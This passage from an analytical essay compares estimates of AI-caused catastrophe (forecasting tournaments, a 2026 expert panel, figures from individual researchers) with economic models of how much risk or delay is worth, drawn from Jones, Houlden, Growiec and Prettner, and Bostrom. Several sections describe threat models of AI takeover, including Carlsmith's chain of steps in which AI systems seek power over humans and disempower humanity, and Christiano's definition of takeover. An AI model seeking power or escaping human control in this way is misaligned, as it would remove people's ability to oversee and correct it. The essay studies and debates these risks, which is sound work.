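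According to Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, the worried group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to come slowly. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. The disagreement was largely about how the world works, as it was among the podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues studied.

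The Forecasting Research Institute announced the first accuracy results for some of the tournament's shorter-range questions in September 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred, and the experts had given 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Anyone who expects slow progress will also expect little danger by 2100, so the superforecasters' low risk estimates deserve less trust than their general record would suggest. The results don't show that the experts are right about extinction.

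### The expert panel of 2026

The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which started in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked them for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median answers:

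| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are for a different event from the 2022 series, so they don't continue it. The event differs from existential catastrophe because it includes a disaster that kills a billion people but leaves the rest free to rebuild, and excludes a permanent AI takeover that kills no one.

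The gap between the rows is the most useful part because it is the closest any of these surveys comes to estimating how much delay would reduce risk. The panel puts the risk by 2100 eight percentage points lower in the slow world, and optimists and pessimists alike explained that slower progress gives policy and society more time to adapt. But progress in the slow world may be slow because AI turned out to be hard to build, which is very different from one government slowing its own companies while their rivals carry on.

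The superforecasters on the panel were more pessimistic than the experts and the public about smaller AI disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. Some forecasters expected such disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, which is the same as LeCun's hope about recoverable failures.

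Even careful forecasters can misdescribe what their own questions measure. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out that it had presented participants' guesses about what the panel would later conclude as if they were probabilities of the events themselves.

### What individual researchers said in late 2026

Several researchers who have worked at leading AI companies gave much higher figures in the autumn of 2026. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute who had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave one in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported Evan Hubinger's view, and EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reported that of Turner, a former Google DeepMind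 scientist. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, gave a one-year estimate in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) and a three-year estimate in a Toronto lecture that Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026).

| Person | Event | Period and condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Turner | AI kills humanity | Ten years | One in three |
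| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No date; the next two to ten years decide it | About 50% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Three years, if development stays as fast as possible | About 50% |

The two 50% figures are for different outcomes. Irving's is for everybody dying. Christiano's is for a takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots" and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, but his definition of a takeover doesn't require any deaths. His estimate also assumes that nobody slows down. He hopes governments will, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even then.

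According to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said in the same lectures that an AI accident is the most likely reason that most people in the room will die. This doesn't imply a probability well above 50%. An AI accident only has to be a more likely cause of death than heart disease or cancer taken separately, and neither accounts for as much as a third of deaths in Canada.

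He told Patel that there is perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the present pace. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his 10% risk of takeover in that time implies about a 30% chance of losing control once superintelligence exists.

Irving says he claims no precision, and that his 50% reflects how many basic questions about AI safety remain open. But open questions alone don't make the odds even, just as they didn't make extinction unlikely when Cowen appealed to them. All these people also spoke up because they were alarmed, and a researcher who puts the risk at 0.1% seldom makes the news, so their statements don't show what the typical researcher thinks. Still, they have spent years working on these systems, so it is hard to accuse them of not understanding the technology.

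### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should disregard estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that nobody can justify any particular estimate. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or claim that a unique event can't have a probability.

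Most risk estimates rest on a reference class, a set of similar past events. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that this count would probably yield a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe present AI, not the future systems people fear.

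A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of recorded small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and can use physics to estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI, where the unknowns are technology and politics.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about existential catastrophe from AI, which consists of six claims about the world by 2070. In 2021 Carlsmith gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. The claims are that people will be able to build powerful AI that acts on plans of its own (65%), that they will have strong incentives to do so (80%), that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that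 look attractive (40%), that some unsafe ones will seek power over humans (65%), that this will grow until humanity has lost all its power (40%), and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplied together, the probabilities give about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Splitting the estimate into factors helps people find where they disagree, but each factor is still a judgment, and small changes compound. If every factor drops by ten percentage points, the estimate falls to 1.6%. If every factor rises by ten points, except the last, which rises to 100%, the estimate becomes almost 13%.

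Thorstad disputes a middle step of the argument. Power is useful for almost any goal, but it doesn't follow that an AI would seek it regardless of the harm. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AIs care so little about people that they would accept the disempowerment of all humanity, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments, including theorems by the same Alex Turner, don't establish this. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. That is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do when nobody could stop it. His main objection is a good reason to distrust a figure like 95%, but it doesn't support a figure like 0.1%, because a step that nobody has proved may still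 be true.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record, like past cases and theory, cannot support a probability of catastrophe. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1% and so exaggerates any danger less likely than that. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

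These enormous numbers depend on mixing rare events with common ones. A test using only rare events would need far fewer forecasts. If the second forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, and 1% were the true rate, the chance that none of them would happen is less than 5%. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration undetectable. But the test would have to use rare events other than an AI catastrophe, and they can still argue that skill at predicting dam failures, for example, may not carry over to AI.

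Narayanan and Kapoor do think that people can usefully forecast AI milestones, and some evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on most of five benchmarks related to AI research. Many of those forecasters expected human-level AI by 2040 and feared its consequences, so people who worry about AI are not always bad at predicting it. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that extinction forecasts run too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. But the tournament's results suggest that forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress.

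### Whether a policy can do without a number

The usual reply is that governments have to act on some estimate, whether or not they write it down, because they will either restrict AI development or let it continue. In the earlier example, a catastrophe would lose 1,000 units and a delay would lose 5. A government that weighs only those losses and refuses the delay is acting as if waiting would lower the risk of catastrophe by less than half a percentage point.

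Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay contains several such thresholds. They write that a 10% risk over a few decades would obviously make AI a top priority, and that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications for policy. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with an estimate of 15%, they replied that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a limit of about 0.015%. They also reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk. That is also a prediction about an unprecedented event, and it has no more of a reference class than the forecasts they criticise. As a commenter on the essay suggested, uncertainty is a problem for both sides.

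The critics also hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Although another part of their position depends on an unstated estimate of the risk, someone could accept this rule without any opinion about the probability of catastrophe, just as people accept rules of evidence in court without guessing how many defendants are guilty. Following the rule would still mean living with whatever the risk turns out to be. The rule is also less neutral than it looks, because a company that builds superintelligence exposes everyone to the consequences of believing that it is safe enough, a belief that reasonable people reject.

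People's opinions about policy give only a vague indication of how much risk they would accept. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. One of them might think the risk is 40%, while another might think it is 3% and consider that too high.

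The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working on safety at OpenAI when he published the blog post *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?* in March 2023. In it he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

Aaronson names a limit of 2%, which is rare for someone who plays down the danger and makes his position testable. The sceptics' 0.12% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are well below his limit, but the tournament experts' 3% is above it, and every figure from the autumn of 2026 is far above it. Someone who shared Aaronson's limit and came to believe Christiano's estimate would have to oppose going ahead. But like Mowshowitz's limit, the 2% applies to giving something up for good, so the risk Aaronson would accept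 to avoid a short pause should be lower. His limit also counts only knowledge as a benefit. Someone who adds cured diseases or economic growth could set it higher, and economists have calculated break-even risks on that basis.

### Deciding with a range instead of one figure

Lohn proposes that forecasters report how much they don't know. For example, a die might have a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. Only one side in six is certain to have a star, so the "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. Based on the visible sides alone, the probability is 1/3, but that single number doesn't show the gap between 1/6 and 4/6, which measures how much is unknown.

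Lohn splits each opinion about AI into certainty that catastrophe will come, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which add up to 1. The probability of catastrophe is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. An estimate of 25% could come from someone who has studied the odds and has values of 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or from someone who has hardly any evidence either way and has values of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. A policymaker would want to know which, because new research could change the second person's estimate a lot but is unlikely to change the first person's much.

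The method is harder to use when combining experts' opinions. For example, two experts might be 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, Lohn calculates a combined belief in catastrophe of 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, one standard rule gives about 4%. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can lead to strange results, and none of them determines what a government should do. It is therefore useful to ask experts how strong their evidence is on each side, as well as for a probability.

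Anyone making a decision still has to combine these opinions, and the result depends heavily on which average they use. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, estimated the risk of catastrophe at 1.6% and argued that ordinary averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. The ordinary average of the two groups' estimates in the adversarial collaboration, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.5%. The geometric mean may better describe the middle of the debate, but the ordinary average is correct for calculating expected losses. If the true risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 10%.

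The two groups needn't be treated as equally credible, and it's often easier to ask how credible the worried group would have to be to justify a delay. Suppose a delay would remove a fifth of the risk, whatever the risk is. If 1,000 units are at stake and waiting loses 5, the delay breaks even at a risk of 2.5%. The weighted average of the two groups' estimates, 20% and 0.12%, reaches 2.5% when the worried group gets a weight of about 12%. To reject this delay because the risk is small, a critic therefore has to be about 88% sure of the sceptics' figure, which is a lot of confidence to place in a forecast with no reference class.

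The effect of a delay is just as uncertain, so it needs a range too. The next table shows how many units a delay would save at four levels of risk. It ignores the fact that the risk estimates are for different events. The delay is worthwhile wherever it saves more than the 5 units it loses.

| Estimate of the risk | Delay removes a fiftieth | Delay removes a fifth | Delay removes half |
|---|---|---|---|
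| 0.12% (sceptics in the collaboration) | 0.024 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 3% (AI experts in 2022) | 0.6 | 6 | 15 |
| 20% (worried group in the collaboration) | 4 | 40 | 100 |
| 50% (Irving) | 10 | 100 | 250 |

Everyone except the sceptics should accept the delay if it removes half the risk or a fifth of it, but even the worried group should refuse if it removes only a fiftieth. No survey described here asked directly how much of the risk a delay would remove. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why this is hard to ask. Astronomers can predict what an asteroid will do if people do nothing, but AI has no such baseline, because making a system do what its users want is already part of making a product that sells.

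Measures with smaller downsides need much less agreement about the risk. One that removed a fifth of the risk and lost only 0.1 units would be worthwhile if the risk were above 0.05%. The sceptics in the collaboration put the risk at 0.12%, so they should support the measure as readily as Irving. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and this one would not, since its whole benefit comes from reducing the risk.

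## Calculating how much risk faster growth would justify

Aaronson named his limit of 2% without calculating it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) derived such limits from assumptions about economic growth, the danger of AI and the value people put on their lives. He imagines a planner who decides for everybody and wants the highest expected welfare. The planner can use an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, but the AI might kill everyone. Jones made up the risk figures for illustration, and Stanford GSB Insights (2024) reported his warning that none of the results is a prediction or a recommendation. The results are useful mainly for showing which assumptions change the answer.

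### Measuring growth and extinction in the same units

The planner needs a way to compare extra consumption with lost lives. Economists usually start from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If people pay $1,000 each to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones uses this $10 million figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, which makes a year of life worth about $250,000. He puts average consumption at around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

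Suppose that running the AI for one more year carries a 1% chance of extinction. Extinction would mean losing something worth six times consumption, so the expected loss is 6% of consumption. Growth adds 10%, so the planner runs the AI. If the chance of extinction is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and the planner doesn't run it. Both the gain and the loss apply to every person and every later year, so the size of the population and the weight given to the future don't affect the decision.

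The planner doesn't run the AI forever, because people value their lives more highly, relative to consumption, as they get richer. Jones's rule is to keep it running until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk.

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right side is 10, so the AI runs until a year of life is worth ten times consumption instead of six. With a 2% risk, the right side is 5, and the value of life is already higher than that, so the planner never starts the AI.

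This second result is sensitive to the consumption figure. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, put consumption per person at $56,000. With that figure, a year of life valued at $250,000 is worth only about 4.5 times annual consumption, and the planner would run the AI for a while even at a 2% risk.

### How quickly extra consumption loses its value

The time it takes for the value of life to rise from six to ten times consumption depends on a number called gamma. Gamma measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as a person gets richer. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if gamma is 1, a quarter as much if gamma is 2, and an eighth as much if gamma is 3. Jones gets these results for 10% growth:

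| Gamma | Yearly risk | Years the AI runs | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 0 | None | 0% |

With a gamma of 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. With a gamma of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. On a scale where death is 0 and a year of present-day American life is 6, doubling consumption raises the value of the year to 6.5, doubling it again raises it to 6.75, and infinite consumption raises it only to 7, so people with these preferences would not accept much risk of death to become rich.

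With a gamma of 1, a 55-fold rise in consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 10, and a two-thirds chance of 10 is better than a certain 6. If the only choices were no AI and 90 years of AI with a 59% chance of extinction, the planner would accept even this greater risk.

### A single choice that nobody can take back

The first model assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, that the economy doesn't grow without AI, and that the danger ends when the planner switches the AI off. Jones's second model keeps only the assumption that the risk arrives at once. The planner either adopts AI permanently, facing a one-time risk of extinction at the start, or never adopts it and keeps 2% growth. People die at a rate of 1% a year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years, and the planner discounts the future slightly.

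The break-even risk is then

1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI if people survive).

With a gamma of 2, welfare is 325 units without AI and about 342 with a successful AI, so the break-even risk is 4.9%. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, and one that immediately makes consumption infinite. The table gives the break-even risk in each case.

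| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If gamma is 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this result unappealing, and the result is a good reason to distrust the top row. With a gamma of 2 or 3, infinite wealth is hardly better than 10% growth, because fast growth soon brings people close to the upper limit on utility.

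These figures are from the November 2023 working paper. The journal version, Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, came out in December 2024 and kept the main conclusion about a gamma above 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) quotes that conclusion from the journal version: "consumption gains have sharply diminishing returns and life becomes increasingly valuable".

### Why longer life changes the answer

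Extra consumption makes each year of life a little better, up to the ceiling. A lower death rate adds years, each worth about as much as the last. Jones says longer life and extinction risk are in the same units, because both change how many years people live.

With his discounting, halving the death rate makes the future worth about a third more. A gamble with a one in four chance of losing everything and otherwise a future worth four-thirds as much has the same expected value as not gambling, since 3/4 × 4/3 = 1. This is why the break-even risks with longer life are all near 25% when gamma is 2 or 3. Growth contributes very little to these figures. With a gamma of 2, an AI that halved the death rate without raising growth would still have a break-even risk of about 26%.

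The calculation can include future generations or leave them out. In Jones's formula, the weight of the future depends on the discount rate minus the birth rate, and he sets that difference at 1%. The table's results therefore apply both to a planner who ignores everyone not yet born and discounts the future at 1% a year, and to one who counts new generations but discounts at a higher rate.

When Jones gives the future much more weight, the effect on the break-even risk depends on whether AI lengthens life. With infinite consumption and a gamma of 2, the break-even risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen life, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%. That increase depends heavily on population growth, though it seems to favor gambling on AI even for people who care most about future generations.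 Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster forever, and with so little discounting the extra people outweigh almost everything else.

Jones notices this and offers an example without endless growth. If the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, the population eventually doubles, and a planner who counts every year of life equally would accept a risk of up to 50%. But this result still depends on a larger population. If the Earth could support only the present number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births. Total years lived would stay the same, so this planner would accept no risk to lengthen life.

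Someone with an impersonal view has a strong reason to gamble for longer lives only if they expect the population to be larger and think that would be better. Someone with a person-affecting view doesn't need either belief, because the people who take the risk also get the extra years. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in his 2026 model of life expectancy.

### How good life is already

The economists Growiec and Prettner use nearly the same method and get far lower limits. In a version of their paper revised in April 2026, they consider an AI that raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but might kill everyone at once. With a 3% discount rate and a gamma of 1.5, which they consider empirically reasonable, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) The limit is 45% with a gamma of 1 and about 0.001%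 with a gamma of 2.

The last figure is thousands of times smaller than Jones's 4.9% for the same gamma, even though the economy grows three times as fast. Most of the difference comes from how the two papers value life. Jones works from what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner start from a subsistence level of consumption, below which people die, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that much. On this scale, life is already almost as good as it can get, so AI can improve it very little.

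With a gamma of 1.5, their numbers imply that a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption. An American who consumes $40,000 a year would have to value a year of life at more than $17 million, and people's actual choices about safety imply a far lower value. Replacing 430 with Jones's six and changing nothing else raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%. Their paper is therefore weak evidence that almost no risk is worth taking, though they are right that the answer changes greatly between a gamma of 1 and a gamma of 2.

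Jones's limits may also be too low. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, relays the economist Philip Trammell's point that someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have lived as well as someone with unlimited wealth today, because many medicines, foods and devices did not exist. If new products keep raising this ceiling on how well people can live, an AI that invents many of them is worth more than the calculation allows.

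### Comparing AI now with AI later

Jones's break-even risks, like Aaronson's 2%, apply to giving up AI for good. But Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden extended the first model to cover a pause.

First, Houlden let the economy grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off, which weakens the case for using it. In Jones's first model, AI in effect got credit for all growth, including growth that would have happened without it. With 10% growth from AI, a 1% yearly risk and a gamma near 1, the planner now runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37. With a gamma of 2, the planner no longer uses it at all.

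Houlden then modelled a six-month pause before using an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause lowered the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases it did slightly more harm than good. It helped only when gamma was low and either the pause cut the risk to 0.9% or the planner discounted the future very little. The largest gain was 3.27% of the value of the future, and the losses were around 0.4%.

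A pause does least for the most cautious planner. A planner with a high gamma runs the AI for only a few years and then switches it off, so there isn't much total risk for a pause to reduce. This result depends on being able to switch the AI off safely. It no longer applies if the danger comes all at once or if nobody can shut the AI down.

Houlden also looked for the best length of pause, assuming the yearly risk keeps falling during the pause. In the original results, a pause was best only if the risk fell fast and either gamma or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code for this part, which had stopped at solutions that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. The corrected code finds more cases where a pause is best, so the original conclusion is unreliable. The error did not affect the six-month results.

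Jones's second model also applies to delay. If gamma is 2 and an AI would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate, the break-even risk is 29%, so the planner would much rather have this AI than never have it, even with a 10% chance that it kills everyone. But the planner would do better to wait a year if that lowered the risk to below about 9.5%.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the yearly American GDP of about $85,000 per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP, mostly because people limited their own activity, in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. (Jones adds that there is little reason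 to think 4% was the right amount.)

The model's result also depends on how well spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction at the end of ten years is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or about $13,400 per American per year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only people alive now, and including one future generation of the same size raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

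Nobody knows how effective the spending would be, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or spending reduced it too little. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not evidence that safety research works. It's also hard to see how AI safety could absorb several percent of GDP without wasting much of it.

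Still, Jones's planner would spend a great deal on safety if an AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone, although the planner would adopt that AI in every case in the earlier table, even without longer lives. So even if Belrose and Pope, who put the chance of catastrophe at about 1%, are right that AI should go ahead, that isn't a reason to spend little on safety. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the chance at 0.12%, and at that level the planner would spend nothing under the main assumptions. These sceptics could still support a safety measure that worked much better than Jones assumes.

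### What the calculation leaves out

The planner's decision binds the whole world, so the model leaves out Cowen's objection that rivals would go ahead anyway. It also leaves out companies' incentives, since they keep much of the profit while everyone shares the risk. Jones notes in the 2025 paper that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. Growiec and Prettner add that the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, who may be unusually willing to gamble and may feel that competition leaves them no choice. A limit on risk that suits the average person doesn't constrain these leaders unless somebody enforces it.

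Jones also assumes that everyone gets the same growth, but shows that people would still disagree about the gamble. With a gamma of 2, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times. For 10% growth, the first would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4%, and the second only about 0.8%. Poor people therefore have the strongest reason to want fast AI, provided they share in the gains. If most of the new wealth goes to people who are already rich, it will improve their lives least, and the poor will take the same risk for very little.

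Jones's model gives extinction no extra weight beyond the deaths of individuals. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is 10% in both cases. Many people think extinction is much worse, because if only 10% died, the survivors could have children and rebuild. Giving extinction extra weight would lower the limits on acceptable risk. The limits would also fall if the model, which counts only death as a catastrophe, included futures in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI.

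The planner also knows the size of the risk from the start. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes its work from Jones's for this reason. Waiting could be worthwhile just because it would let people learn how dangerous AI is, as in a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, but a planner who already knows the risk doesn't have that reason to wait.

### Comparing the limits with estimates of the risk

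The sceptics' 0.12% is below every break-even risk in Jones's table, so at that risk adopting AI is justified whatever gamma is and whether or not AI lengthens life. The 3% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament is acceptable for growth alone if gamma is 2, but not if it is 3. The worried group's 20% in the later study is acceptable only if gamma is near 1 or AI greatly lengthens life. Irving's 50% is acceptable only if gamma is near 1 and AI also brings longer lives or almost unlimited wealth. Two people who agree on a risk of 3% or 20% can therefore disagree about whether to adopt AI because they value wealth differently or expect different things from medicine. Jones's calculation can't establish whose estimate of the risk is right.

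For anyone who puts the risk between about 5% and 30% and gamma around 2, the case for taking that risk depends almost entirely on AI lengthening people's lives. Jones assumes that an AI able to raise growth to 10% would also produce great medical advances, but he gives no separate evidence that it would halve the death rate. He also assumes that people can't get this benefit any other way. If safer, more limited AI systems could also halve the death rate, the dangerous system's only added benefit would be the extra growth, and with a gamma of 2 its break-even risk would fall from 29% to about 4%. Critics who justify a large risk by the lives AI will save therefore need evidence that saving them requires the dangerous system.

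## Calculating what a delay costs in lives

About 170,000 people die every day, a figure Bostrom uses in his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence. If a superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, about 62 million people would die in each year of delay, or 0.8% of the 8 billion people alive now. Extinction would kill all 8 billion. So if only people alive today count, a one-year delay breaks even when it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points, and a ten-year delay when it lowers the risk by about 8 points.

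By this calculation, someone who puts the risk from AI at 2% couldn't justify a ten-year delay even if it removed all of the risk. At 20%, the delay would have to remove about two-fifths of the risk to be justified.

The count is crude because it gives equal weight to the deaths of a 90-year-old and a child, and includes deaths that no technology would prevent. Slow clinical trials wouldn't shrink the figure much, because launching a year later pushes the whole schedule back a year. The count also leaves out everyone who isn't born yet, which changes the answer more than any other omission. In papers 23 years apart, Bostrom calculated the trade-off with and without future people and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

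### Counting everyone who could ever live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people an advanced civilisation could support if it spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it contains about 10 trillion stars and that ten billion people could live around each one, which makes 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives for a century, or about three billion seconds, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion possible lives. He put the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second if the civilisation ran human minds on computers.

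He concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although this argument seems to favor extreme haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the future will last a billion years, starting ten million years late loses 1% of it, which equals the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing everything. He therefore wrote that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On the same assumption, a ten-year delay loses one part in a hundred million, so it breaks even if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

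Many people distrust a calculation in which such a tiny probability can justify so much. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking this literally. A government that did so could justify killing a million people for a reduction in risk that nobody could ever measure. It also couldn't know whether its policy had lowered the risk by that amount or raised it by as much.

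This is a good reason not to base policy on millionths of a percentage point, but the impersonal case for delay doesn't depend on them. If humanity has only ten thousand years ahead of it, a ten-year delay loses a thousandth of the future and breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If humanity has a thousand years, the delay breaks even at one point. Neither figure involves astronomical numbers, and both are well below the 8 points the same delay needs when only people alive today count.

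Bostrom saw in 2003 that the person-affecting view, by contrast, gives people a reason to want technology to advance quickly. If nobody alive would live long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies, extinction would cut about 40 years from each existing life. He called this a large disaster, but one comparable to poverty or disease. However, he thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people alive then would share in that future, perhaps because medicine learned to stop ageing. They would have to survive until it arrived, and faster progress would make that more likely. The 2026 paper puts numbers on this argument.

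### Counting only people alive now

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die a little later. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, a person would live about 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years on average.

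If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. This resembles the limits near 25% that Jones found for an AI that halves the death rate. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the 33% would become 67%, because each of the 60 years would count double.

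The 97% break-even risk assumes that the alternative is giving up superintelligence forever, which few people propose. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, seem to favour building it eventually. It is therefore more useful to ask when to launch it.

### How long to wait

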